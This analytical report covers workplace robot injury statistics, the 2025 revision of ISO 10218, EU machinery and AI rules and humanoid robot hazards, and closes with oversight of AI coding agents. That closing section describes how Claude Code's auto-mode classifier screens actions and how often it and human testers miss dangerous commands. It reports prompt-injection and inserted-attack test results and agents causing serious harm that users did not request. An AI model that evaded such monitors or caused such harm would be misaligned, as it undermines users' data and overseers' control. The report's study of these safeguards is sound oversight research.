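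### Why NIOSH once counted 61

NIOSH (2017) had published a higher figure, 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, when it announced its Center for Occupational Robotics Research. According to ISHN's *NIOSH announces new robotics research center* (2017), that figure came from the same census. Layne found a third fewer deaths even though he covered two more years. His paper doesn't mention the 61, and NIOSH's current overview, *Robotics in the Workplace*, gives 41 without explaining the change.

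The most likely reason is that Layne checked each match. For example, he dropped deaths whose descriptions mentioned a robot only as part of the victim's usual job. A raw keyword search picks up many such cases. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot" include an employee who died of natural causes in April 2023. When researchers in Ohio searched injury claims for robot-related words, they discarded 55% of the matches after reading them. If the 61 came from a search with little or no checking, a drop of this size is unsurprising. But NIOSH published no method for that figure, and its staff may have used a broader definition of a robot.

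The lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate. Layne thinks he missed some deaths because his search left out words such as "manipulator" and "effector" and some descriptions were too brief to confirm that a robot was involved.

In 2017 NIOSH also expected robot deaths to increase as companies bought more robots and let people work closer to them. Layne's figures show no increase through 2017. OSHA's list contains several later deaths, including a worker whom a robot arm crushed in February 2024. But the list is a set of keyword matches, which can't establish a trend.

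### Severe injuries from 2015 to 2022

Sanders, Sener and Chen (2024) found in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* that the 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports caused 93 injuries. Stationary robots accounted for 54 accidents and 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots accounted for 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet.

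Mobile robots were involved in 30% of these accidents but only 17% of the deaths in Layne's study. The spread of warehouse vehicles could explain the difference, though the two studies also cover different years and different degrees of harm. A count of injuries from "robots without fences" would combine vehicles that run over feet with arms that trap hands, and the vehicle injuries don't show whether it was safe to remove the fence around an arm.

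Sanders and colleagues also suggested that injury reports include the robot's model number, which would let researchers identify the arms sold for collaborative applications.

### A thousand claims in Ohio

The largest collection of robot injury records comes from Ohio's public insurer for workplace injuries, which covers about two-thirds of the state's workers. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, searched 20 years of claims for robot-related words and found 2,399 possible cases. Three reviewers independently rated how likely it was that a robot was involved in each case, discussed the uncertain ones, and kept 1,076.

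Most of the injuries were minor. In 85% of the claims, the insurer paid only for medical care, and the worker missed no more than seven days of work. The other 15% accounted for 91% of the $8.3 million in costs. Claims from six workers who could never work again made up about half of the total cost.

Many of the injuries had little to do with a moving robot arm. Overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts for a robot, made up 21% of the claims, and falls, slips and trips made up another 11%. An object or machine struck the worker in 301 claims and caught or squeezed the worker in 144. Those 445 claims, about 41% of the total, are the closest to the accidents that fences and contact limits should prevent. Some of them may involve a dropped part or a tool instead of the robot.

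Staffing agencies, which are classified in the service sector, accounted for 114 of its 158 claims. In 98 of those 114, the temporary worker was placed in a manufacturing plant. Suresh and colleagues point out that temporary workers often don't know the workplace and get too little safety training. This matters for fenceless cells, where safety may depend on each worker knowing how the robot behaves.

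The claims data also miss some workers. Most very large employers insure themselves, so the data may not cover some of the biggest car plants. The insurer doesn't cover the self-employed or many temporary workers, and some injured people never file a claim because they fear retaliation or don't understand the system.

### What "collaborative" means in the Ohio figures

Suresh and colleagues report that 75.7% of the claims involved robotic arms for collaborative applications in a shared workspace. This figure doesn't measure the share of robot injuries that cobots cause.

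The reviewers had to work from descriptions of one to three sentences, which workers, employers or clinics had written for an insurance claim and not for safety research. From these they tried to judge four features of each accident:

| Feature | Finding | Claims | Opposite finding | Claims | Could not be determined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | Fixed base | 937 | Mobile | 64 | 75 |
| Collaboration | Collaborative | 815 | Autonomous or automatic | 34 | 227 |
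| Cage | Uncaged | 336 | Caged | 150 | 590 |
| Power | Powered | 522 | Unpowered | 202 | 352 |

The study classified a claim as collaborative if it involved an application such as assembly, material handling, quality inspection or welding. Companies have long used conventional robots behind fences for the same jobs, and welders were the largest occupation among the claimants. The label probably means that a person was working with or around the robot, which is true of almost anyone a robot injures.

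Ohio's manufacturers had 68 robot claims in 2001. Few if any of those robots can have been cobots, because ISO first allowed people to share a robot's workspace five years later, and Universal Robots installed its first arms about seven years later.

The cage figures don't support the "collaborative" label either. Even if the reviewers had coded every uncaged robot as collaborative, at least 479 of the 815 collaborative claims involved a robot that was caged or whose cage status was unknown. A collaborative application in ISO's sense can take place inside a fence, but it is unlikely that so many did.

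For 55% of the claims, the description wasn't detailed enough to establish whether the robot had a cage. Among the other 486 claims, 69% involved uncaged robots. That figure isn't reliable evidence against removing fences, because the uncaged share of all claims could be anywhere from 31%, if every unclear case involved a caged robot, to 86%, if none did. The 336 uncaged robots also probably include many of the 64 mobile ones. For example, the reviewers coded a driverless vehicle as uncaged after its wheel ran over a worker's hand.

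### Whether standards lowered the claims

Claims fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020. Claims for more than a week off work fell by 61%, and manufacturing claims fell by 66%, from 68 to 23 a year. Suresh and colleagues link the decline to the 2006 and 2011 robot standards and the 2012 and 2016 provisions for collaborative applications, "perhaps providing evidence of their effectiveness".

The idea is plausible, since an interlock that works or a safer manual mode should prevent some injuries. But it can't be tested with the Ohio data, which include no count of the robots in use and no reliable employee numbers for all employers, so injury rates can't be calculated. If the number of robots in Ohio grew, as it did worldwide, the risk per robot fell by more than half. If Ohio's factories employed fewer people near robots by 2020, or if more large firms switched to insuring themselves, claims would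 have fallen without any robot becoming safer.

There was also no comparison group. The obvious one would be claims from machines that the robot standards don't cover, such as presses and conveyors. If those claims also halved, the cause was probably something common to all of manufacturing. If they stayed level, the case for the standards would be much stronger.

The timing of the standards does little to show whether they contributed to the decline. The four dates fall within an 11-year span of the 20-year period, so almost any steady decline would overlap with at least one of them. The researchers estimated the overall trend and didn't report whether the decline became steeper after any of the standards. The 2012 American edition mainly concerned new installations, so any effect on the total would have been gradual.

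National deaths did not decline over a similar period, as far as Layne's figures show. Deaths are too few to settle whether the standards helped, and a standard could prevent many cuts and bruises without preventing the rare fatal crushing. But anyone who credits the standards with the drop in Ohio's claims should also explain why they had no visible effect on deaths.

Suresh and colleagues are less cautious about the service sector, where they say claims have risen and the trend needs attention. The increase, from six claims in 2001 to eight in 2020, was not statistically significant.

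### The missing denominator

The same gap makes it impossible to compare injury rates for fenced and fenceless robots. In the Ohio claims, uncaged robots outnumber caged ones by 2.24 to 1. If the undetermined cases split in the same proportion and only one robot in ten in Ohio had no cage, an uncaged robot would have been about 20 times as likely to injure someone as a caged one. If nine in ten had none, which the data also allow, it would have been about a quarter as likely.

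NIOSH cites industry figures showing that the number of industrial robots in American factories grew by 10% in 2022, but even a complete count of robots wouldn't include how many people work within reach of them or for how long. A fenced robot that nobody approaches for weeks counts the same as a cobot that shares a bench with a worker all day. The best measure would be injuries per hour that people spend within reach of a robot, and employers would have to record those hours.

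Some research does measure injuries per worker, but it counts injuries of every kind, not only those caused by robots. EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries* (2024) reports an estimate that 1.34 more robots per 1,000 workers reduce work injuries by 1.2 per 100 full-time workers. Taken literally, that is about nine fewer injuries for each additional robot, which seems too many for the robots alone to explain. Total injuries could fall even if robots sometimes hurt people, because the robots may have taken over work that hurt people more often.

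Findings from other countries have similar limits. Suresh and colleagues cite a German study that linked exposure to robots to a 4% decline in physically demanding work and a 5% decline in disability. They also cite research from developing countries in which injury rates rose in the first years after industries adopted robots, then fell as safety regulation took hold. Neither source separates fenced cells from open ones.

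Studies of robot accidents mostly point to maintenance, and Layne was not surprised that American deaths followed the pattern already known from Sweden and Japan. The earlier work listed by Suresh and colleagues includes a South Korean analysis of crushing deaths in manufacturing, which concentrates on non-routine work on machinery, and a Finnish study that draws lessons from accidents for robots that interact with people. They say this research aims to identify causes. None of it supplies the injury rates needed to compare robots with and without fences.

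### No separate record for force-limited arms

None of these American datasets counts injuries from force-limited arms. Layne thought that most of the 41 deaths he studied involved traditional industrial robots, but he had no model names because the census removes them. Ohio's "collaborative" category doesn't identify the arms either. Schoonover and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the lack of standard codes for robot injuries made it hard to tell even how often they happen. The Bureau of Labor Statistics was considering a separate code for robots when Layne published his study, but a general code would not distinguish a cobot from a welding robot.

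The lack of recorded deaths from force-limited arms is mildly reassuring. These arms are usually light and slow, and a death would probably attract investigators. The lack of deaths is weak evidence about lesser injuries. A forearm bruised or a finger broken by a cobot could appear in Ohio's data as a claim involving "a robot", or not at all if the worker sees no doctor. These records can't show whether the contact limits in ISO/TS 15066 are too strict, too lax or about right.

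### Whether anyone is still counting

In the United States, most of this work comes from NIOSH, which opened a robotics centre in 2017 whose tasks include monitoring injury trends. In April 2025 the health department sent layoff notices to about 90% of NIOSH's roughly 1,000 employees, according to AIHA's *HHS Reverses NIOSH Staffing Cuts* (2026). ASSP's *Department of Health and Human Services Reinstates Some NIOSH Positions* cites a news report that the Division of Safety Research, whose director had managed the robotics centre when it opened, got all its staff back a few weeks later. In January 2026 the department revoked all the layoff notices.

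The centre's parent institute published the Ohio study in 2026, and that November the centre asked the public which research on humanoid robots at work should come first. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists eight questions, including which hazards deserve most attention, and gives 22 February 2027 as the deadline for comments.

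It is less clear how much the centre can do. Safety+Health's *Federal government revokes layoff notices for NIOSH staff* noted that many employees had presumably found other jobs during the months away. In October 2026, ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* reported that the CDC, NIOSH's parent agency, was slow to hire after losing 30% of its workforce, though this figure covers the whole agency.

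### How far accidents shaped the rules

Accidents shaped the early rules, mostly through individual cases and small surveys. The clearest example is Japan, where a survey of six accidents, including Urada's death, preceded the 1983 requirement to stop a robot before inspecting or repairing it. The link is weaker in the United States, where the industry was already drafting its standard when the Michigan operator died, and lockout rules were never specific to robots.

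American deaths still occur mainly during maintenance, decades after these rules appeared. For traditional robots, Layne recommends making sure that people respect the guarded area and completely shutting down and locking out the power before non-routine work. Both measures were familiar by the 1980s, so the records point more to people breaking the rules, or finding them hard to follow when a machine jams, than to missing rules.

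Injury statistics played almost no part in the decision to let robots work without fences. The studies by Layne, Sanders and colleagues, and Suresh and colleagues appeared between 2023 and 2026, years after ISO had allowed a shared workspace and published its contact limits. Injury records could not have replaced the laboratory work behind those limits, because an injury report doesn't include the force of the contact. But only factory records could confirm that the limits protect workers, because laboratory tests can't show how often people get hurt in real cells.

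Japan came closest to using accident data before it relaxed its fence rule. But the most common accidents in the analysis by Hoshi and colleagues happened during maintenance and inspection, while the ministry's 2013 notice dealt with people and robots sharing a space during production.

Whether removing the fence makes maintenance safer or more dangerous is therefore untested. A force-limited arm might do less harm to someone clearing a jam, as long as its limits stay active and its tool is blunt. A large robot that relies on sensors and restarts on its own when the area seems clear could cause another accident like the one with the forklift in Washington.

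## ISO 10218:2025 and the robots it does not cover

In February 2025 ISO published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218, the first since 2011. Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, says that the biggest conceptual change was to state requirements that the 2011 edition only implied. She leads the working group that wrote the standard and runs compliance at Universal Robots. For example, she says the old edition required no safety margin for the forces on an arm that swings a heavy part, although no arm could work without one.

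The revision took nearly eight years. IDEC's *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026) suggests that this was because technology kept changing and the experts took extra care with a standard used in so many industries. These are a supplier's guesses, but the amount of work makes a long revision plausible. The group had 160 members from several continents. Part 2 tripled in length to 223 pages, and the numbering of the final drafts indicates that each part had a second final draft. The group also had to merge in ISO/TS 15066 and two technical reports, on grippers and on stations where people load parts by hand.

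### What the new edition requires

The new edition drops the term "collaborative robot". It treats collaboration as a property of the application, so in principle any industrial robot could be used in a collaborative application. Universal Robots had already argued in 2016 for judging each application separately.

ISO also cut the techniques for sharing a space from four to three, leaving hand guiding, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025), by researchers at Italy's public insurer for workplace accidents, notes that the monitored stop no longer counts as a collaborative technique. Integrators can still use it, because the final draft of Part 2 keeps a monitored standstill among the safety functions.

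Nelson Shea says that Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from "just a few" in the 2011 edition, and that every robot maker has gaps to close. One new function is a normal stop for occasions such as the end of a shift. It should keep workers from using the emergency stop as an off switch.

The 2011 edition generally required performance level d with a redundant structure for all safety functions. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by committee member Matthias Umbreit, explains that Part 2 now gives each function its own default level. The protective stop, triggered by a light curtain or gate switch, needs level d, while the emergency stop needs only level c, probably because it backs up other safeguards. A designer may depart from a default after a more thorough risk assessment.

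Ferraro and colleagues point out a second relaxation, which lets a robot's safety functions reach level d without full redundancy if the probability of a dangerous failure is below 4.43 in ten million per hour. That is about one failure in 258 years of continuous running. A single channel that the controller tests at intervals can now qualify, but a fault could disable the function until the next test. The old redundancy requirement was meant to prevent this.

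The edition also adds requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety. An intruder could raise a robot's speed limit over the factory network, and a high performance level doesn't protect against that any more than it protects against a wrongly entered setting.

### Class I and Class II

Part 1 now sorts robots into two classes. An arm belongs to Class I only if it meets all three of these limits, which Ferraro and colleagues took from the final draft and Shida (2026), in *What evolving robot standards mean for implementations of cobots*, repeats:

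| Property | Class I limit |
|---|---|
| Mass of the moving parts | 10 kg |
| Highest speed the arm can reach | 250 mm per second |
| Highest force the arm can exert | 50 N |

Every other arm is Class II. The limits apply to what the arm can physically do, so a fast arm with a software speed limit is still Class II. Japan's labour ministry used a similar idea in 1983 when it exempted robots with small motors. The Class I limits, however, apply to the whole arm instead of one motor, and meeting them reduces the requirements but does not remove them.

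Class I is very narrow. The UR10e's moving parts weigh about 30 kg and the Franka Emika arm's about 11 kg, and both can move much faster than 250 mm per second. Most of the cobots that made fenceless work common are therefore Class II and must meet the same basic requirements as a welding robot.

The standard requires the manufacturer to measure the maximum clamping force, downwards and sideways, over a contact area of 0.5 cm², so 50 N produces a pressure of 100 N/cm². Ferraro and colleagues conclude that both values are below the pain limits for every part of the body. Both are below ISO's own limits, but most of the Mainz volunteers felt pain at the jaw muscle well below 50 N, and the Fraunhofer team's pressure limit there was less than a third of 100 N/cm². A Class I arm could therefore hurt someone, though it is unlikely to cause serious injury with a blunt surface.

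Ferraro and colleagues also found unclear points in the draft. One passage gave the contact area as 0.5 cm² and another as 1 cm², and the larger area would halve the pressure from a given force. The draft did not clearly define "clamping force", which they read as the force of a sustained squeeze. By the spring formula, assuming half the arm's mass counts, an arm at the mass and speed limits would hit a trapped hand with a peak force of about 150 N. That is three times the Class I force limit, and a test of the squeeze alone would miss it.

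Because a Class I arm is weak, its safety functions need to meet only level b, which allows one dangerous failure in about 11 to 38 years of continuous running. Its teach pendant needs an enabling device only if the risk assessment requires one. Shida writes that Class I robots may do certain collaborative tasks "without any safety features", but both classes still need an emergency stop, and the integrator must assess the risks.

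The lower level can cause problems during integration. Suppose an integrator fits a Class I arm with a gripper whose stop function reaches level c. If stopping safely requires both to stop, the combined function reaches only level b, because the weaker part limits it. Ferraro and colleagues describe two remedies. The integrator can improve the arm's own controls, which is impossible with the simplest designs, or add an independent safety function outside the arm. A company that buys a cheap Class I arm for a task with a dangerous tool may therefore have to pay for the missing reliability during integration.

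### Whether ISO/TS 15066 still exists

The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) describes the new edition as consolidating ISO/TS 15066. But ISO still lists that 2016 specification as published and marks it for revision, and its catalogue page for Part 2 (ISO, 2025) describes Part 2 and the specification as complementary. Nelson Shea reconciles these accounts by explaining that the requirements are now in ISO 10218 and that the specification is to become a standard of its own "in due course". An integrator building a cell today should follow Part 2, which contains the contact limits. The clamping and impact limits are in the same form as in 2016, so the overlap should cause little practical conflict.

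### How countries adopted it

The Robot Report expected revised American and Canadian versions later in 2025, and the American R15.06 has since appeared. It remains voluntary.

European standards bodies adopted the text soon after publication, but it had no special legal effect until the European Commission listed it in the Official Journal on 7 September 2026, about nineteen months later. IBF Solutions reports that the listing had been in doubt because of an unresolved copyright issue, which followed a European Court of Justice ruling on access to standards.

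*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (European Commission, 2026) added the 2025 edition to the list for the old Machinery Directive, but repeals the whole list on 20 January 2027, when the Directive ends. Manufacturers who follow the edition are therefore presumed to meet the law for only about four and a half months. After that, the standard needs a listing under the new Machinery Regulation to create the same presumption. Until such listings exist, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and to consider the state of science and technology in order to limit their liability.

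### The Machinery Regulation and safety functions that learn

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, applies directly in every member state from 20 January 2027. Integrators of most robot cells can still declare conformity without an outside check. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that require third-party assessment, and two of them concern machine learning. One covers safety components and the other covers systems built into machines, when these use machine learning to ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour".

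The rules depend on what the software is used for. A neural network that detects people and stops the robot performs a safety function and may need an outside assessment. That requirement doesn't apply to a network that only chooses how the arm picks up a bracket while a conventional controller enforces the speed and force limits. Manufacturers therefore have a good reason to keep machine learning out of their safety functions.

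It is less clear what "self-evolving" means. Intertek (2025), a testing company, reads the term to include a camera system that is trained to recognise people and then frozen before sale, because the training produced behaviour that nobody programmed and that is hard to predict. On this reading, most machine learning in safety functions needs an outside assessment. But the Regulation requires manufacturers to assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour after it goes on the market, which suggests that the term refers to systems that keep changing in use. Intertek would benefit from the broader reading, but its concern about unpredictability is reasonable, since a frozen network can still miss a person in a posture that was rare in its training data.

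The Regulation's safety requirements for machines designed to evolve and to work with some autonomy go further than the old Directive:

- The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space.
- The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change them in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
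- Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times.
- Where relevant, the machine must tell operators what it is about to do and why, in a way they can understand.

The first two requirements allow the behaviour to change within a fixed boundary. The last addresses the old danger of an idle robot that looks switched off and then moves.

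### What the 2026 change to the AI Act did

A machine with a learned safety function could also have fallen under the EU's AI Act, its general 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The Act's rules for "high-risk" systems include risk management and human oversight. Manufacturers might therefore have had to satisfy two laws for one component.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this in July 2026 by moving machinery to a part of the AI Act's annex where only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly. In exchange, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains that manufacturers should no longer need separate assessments under the two laws, and that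 the level of protection will depend on what the Commission writes. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the change came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

From January 2027 to August 2028, the Machinery Regulation may apply without the added AI requirements, though its own rules on learning systems and outside assessment will still apply. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* notes that manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show conformity until machinery has its own.

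The provisions the Commission must carry over include the AI Act's duties to monitor products after sale and report serious incidents. If these duties stay strong, makers of learned safety functions will have a reporting duty that no regime imposed as a condition for removing fences. That duty would cover only serious incidents involving machines with such functions.

### A robot that falls when it stops

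ISO 10218 treats a stopped robot as safer than a moving one. An arm bolted to the floor has brakes that hold its joints when the power goes off. But a two-legged robot has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so cutting the power makes it fall.

A hypothetical 60 kg robot whose centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor would release up to about 530 joules in a fall. By comparison, the 15 kg arm that would have exceeded the force limit on a trapped hand, moving at 1.35 m/s, carried about 14 joules. A 1.7 m tall robot can also hit anyone within roughly 1.7 m of it if it falls, which the formula for the protective separation distance doesn't take into account.

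The safe response for a walking robot is probably a controlled crouch, or a step to regain balance followed by sitting down. Both need power, sensors and a working controller throughout. On a fixed arm, the safety system can remove the power without relying on the main controller. On a walking robot, the balance controller becomes part of the safety function, and a fault in it can cause the fall that the stop is supposed to prevent.

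The Machinery Regulation leaves some room for this. An emergency stop must not create additional risks and may trigger protective movements, which could include a crouch. But the Regulation also requires that a power interruption not lead to a hazardous situation, and a walking robot with a dead battery can hardly comply unless people stay away from it. The general principles allow a manufacturer to come as close to a requirement as the state of the art permits. Assessors and courts will have to decide how far that excuses a robot that can fall on a worker.

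ISO 10218 covers humanoid robots only in part. Its definition of an industrial robot includes an arm on a mobile platform, so the contact limits can apply to a humanoid's arms in a factory. The standard excludes the hazards of mobility and doesn't cover places open to the public. According to a proposal for a new standard, which the British trade association MTA circulated, no ISO safety standard covered industrial robots that balance actively, even though some were already at work in industrial facilities.

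That proposal became ISO 25785-1. The Serbian standards institute's page for *ISO/WD 25785-1* shows a working draft in June 2025, and a parallel European project began in January 2026, according to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*. By mid-2026 ISO had sent a committee draft for consultation. The text can still change a great deal and must pass further votes before publication. The draft covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.

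The draft covers only the robot itself. ISO plans a second part for integrators, who will decide where the robot walks and who may come near it. For fixed arms, ISO published the robot makers' part in 2006 and the integrators' part five years later. If ISO does the same for humanoids, companies could buy conforming robots well before there is an agreed way to put them to work among people.

In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the Californian humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court. According to CNBC, he alleged that Figure had dismissed him after he warned executives that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. His complaint relied on impact tests that he said had produced forces far above the pain limits. Figure replied that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations were false.

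The two parties' claims in the lawsuit don't establish how hard the robot hits. High forces would be unsurprising in a machine built to carry loads, and they matter much more if the company intends people to work within its reach than if the robot works behind a barrier. An integrator of a cobot cell would have to keep force measurements in the technical file, but no published standard yet specifies the equivalent evidence for a walking robot.

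### A risk assessment without a fixed program

Learned control causes a different problem, which also affects fixed arms. An integrator normally assesses a known movement and, under the COVR procedure, tests the cell again whenever the program changes.

A robot that chooses its movements from camera images has no fixed program to test. Conventional programs can also branch on a sensor signal, but an engineer can list the branches. A robot that chooses its own movements can follow different paths in two runs of the same task, and its arm may press a hand against a surface that nobody listed as a hazard. Measuring a few contacts gives weaker evidence than it would for a fixed program, because nobody knows where the arm will strike. Retraining the network may change the arm's paths throughout the workspace, even if the robot gets better at the task.

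The integrator can respond by assessing all the space the arm can reach instead of its expected path. Conventional safety functions, which the learned software can't alter, would limit the arm's position, speed and force. The integrator would then find the worst possible contact in each zone and limit the arm's speed accordingly. Near a bench, where the arm could trap a hand, a 15 kg arm would have to stay at about 0.13 m/s whatever the network outputs. The robot would be slower, but an unexpected movement would stay within limits that someone has checked. This is close to the Machinery Regulation's requirement for a defined task and movement space.

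Limits on speed and space don't cover what the robot picks up. A programmed arm handles the parts in its risk assessment, but a robot trained to follow spoken requests might take a screwdriver or a knife from the same bench. ISO's pressure limits assume contact with blunt surfaces. The integrator would have to keep sharp objects out of reach or use a gripper that can't hold them, because the safety controller measures the arm's speed and force and doesn't detect what it is holding.

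## AI agents that work with fewer human approvals

An AI agent, like a robot with learned control, chooses its own steps, so nobody can list them all beforehand. Many agents write software. A coding agent asked to fix a bug reads files, edits them, runs commands and checks the results until it finishes or needs help. Most commands are harmless, but a wrong one can delete a database or publish a password.

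Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how people supervise coding agents. They sell such agents (Claude Code and Codex, respectively), so they have a commercial interest in finding that less supervision is enough, although some of their figures are unflattering.

### Five ways to oversee an agent

Human oversight is people's ability to watch, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does. For an agent, it takes five main forms:

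| Form | When it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Before the action | The person has to understand every command and keep paying attention |
| Confining the agent to a sandbox, a restricted computing environment | Before and during the work | The boundary may have gaps, and the agent can still do damage inside it |
| Stopping the agent | During the work | Someone has to notice the problem in time |
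| Watching logs of what the agent does | During or after the work | The logs are too long for people to read in full |
| Reviewing the result | After the work | Finished code may not show what the agent did along the way |

Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards is enough when people can undo a mistake, but not when the agent has emailed a customer or leaked a secret. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions that other companies' agents took using Claude, of which about 8,000 (0.8%) appeared irreversible. Some human involvement was apparent in 73% of all the actions, but the share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones. Claude itself classified the actions, and Anthropic could see individual actions but not the wider systems its customers had built.

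An agent can also stop to ask for clarification. Claude Code did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments, and an agent that is wrongly confident won't ask.

### From approving every command to an automatic check

Claude Code originally asked for permission before every command and file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes this as a safe default that kept users from starting a large task and walking away. According to Anthropic's documentation, people who repeatedly click "approve" may also pay less attention to what they are approving.

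In October 2025 Anthropic offered a sandbox as a partial replacement for permission prompts (*Beyond permission prompts*, 2025). The user decides in advance which files and network connections the agent may use, and the agent works freely within those limits. In Anthropic's own use, this cut permission prompts by 84%. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. Users could also switch off all prompts, though the company considered this unsafe in most situations.

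Auto mode asks for fewer approvals but still checks each action. Before Claude acts, a classifier, an AI model that sorts actions into safe and risky, checks whether the action is destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude goes back to asking for approval each time. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending a user's code or passwords to an outside party.

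Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). When it announced this change, large business customers still had to opt in, but it planned to switch them over too. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

Anthropic's main reason for asking for fewer approvals is that users approved 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work. People seem to scrutinise a plan more readily than a single command, which suggests that approving fewer, larger decisions could be better oversight than approving many small ones.

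Many users had also already abandoned the prompts, so for them auto mode adds a check. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off.

The change also has commercial benefits. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Auto mode users at business customers submit about 25% more code changes for review, though early adopters may already have been more productive.

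Users were giving Claude Code more freedom before the default changed. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving actions to monitoring the work and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow or doing too much (17%). These interruptions were mostly about getting the work done properly, and they don't show that users would notice a dangerous command.

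### How well people and classifiers catch a dangerous command

The best evidence for auto mode is an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
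|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Keeping them as a second check behind the classifier would have added little, because they caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands it missed. Together, the testers and the classifier would have caught 89.6%.

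The comparison is less favourable to the classifier than it looks. The testers had nothing to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, so developers protecting their own data might do better. The classifier also missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and an agent that works unattended for hours issues more of them. At these rates, if agents attempted nearly eight times as many dangerous commands, auto mode would let through as many as the testers did.

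Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model judged how severe any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs overall. Auto mode was still optional, so the people who chose it may have worked on different tasks or been more careful.

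Outside testers tested the classifier on harder cases. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to take over the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its own automatic reviewer. Only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models without auto mode, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models, and the test is weak evidence for the classifier. Anthropic commissioned the comparison, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly afterwards.

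Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions before high-stakes changes to live systems. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), the company also holds that safety depends on fixed limits on the files, network and programs an agent can use, and not only on prompts or the model's training. Auto mode isn't a fixed limit, because its classifier judges each case and can be wrong. Anthropic's documentation therefore treats a sandbox as most important when users rely on few prompts or leave the agent unattended.

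### What a success rate leaves out

A user deciding whether to leave an agent alone will also want to know how often it succeeds. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from November on the company's own researchers, gives estimates for tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Task | Earlier in 2026 | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person two to four hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
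| Work that would take a person four to eight hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | not given | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code that runs finished models and serves them to users | not given | 25% (August to October) |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise doesn't measure capability alone, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). In its September report under the same main title, which gives success rates for January to July, OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention, and that people still set research priorities and decided whether to release a system.

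These figures don't measure harm. A failed task may do no damage, for instance if the code doesn't run and the researcher throws it away. Monitoring has by far the highest success rate of the four tasks, but its failures could be worse and may need the closest attention, because a missed fault in a training run may go unnoticed for days.

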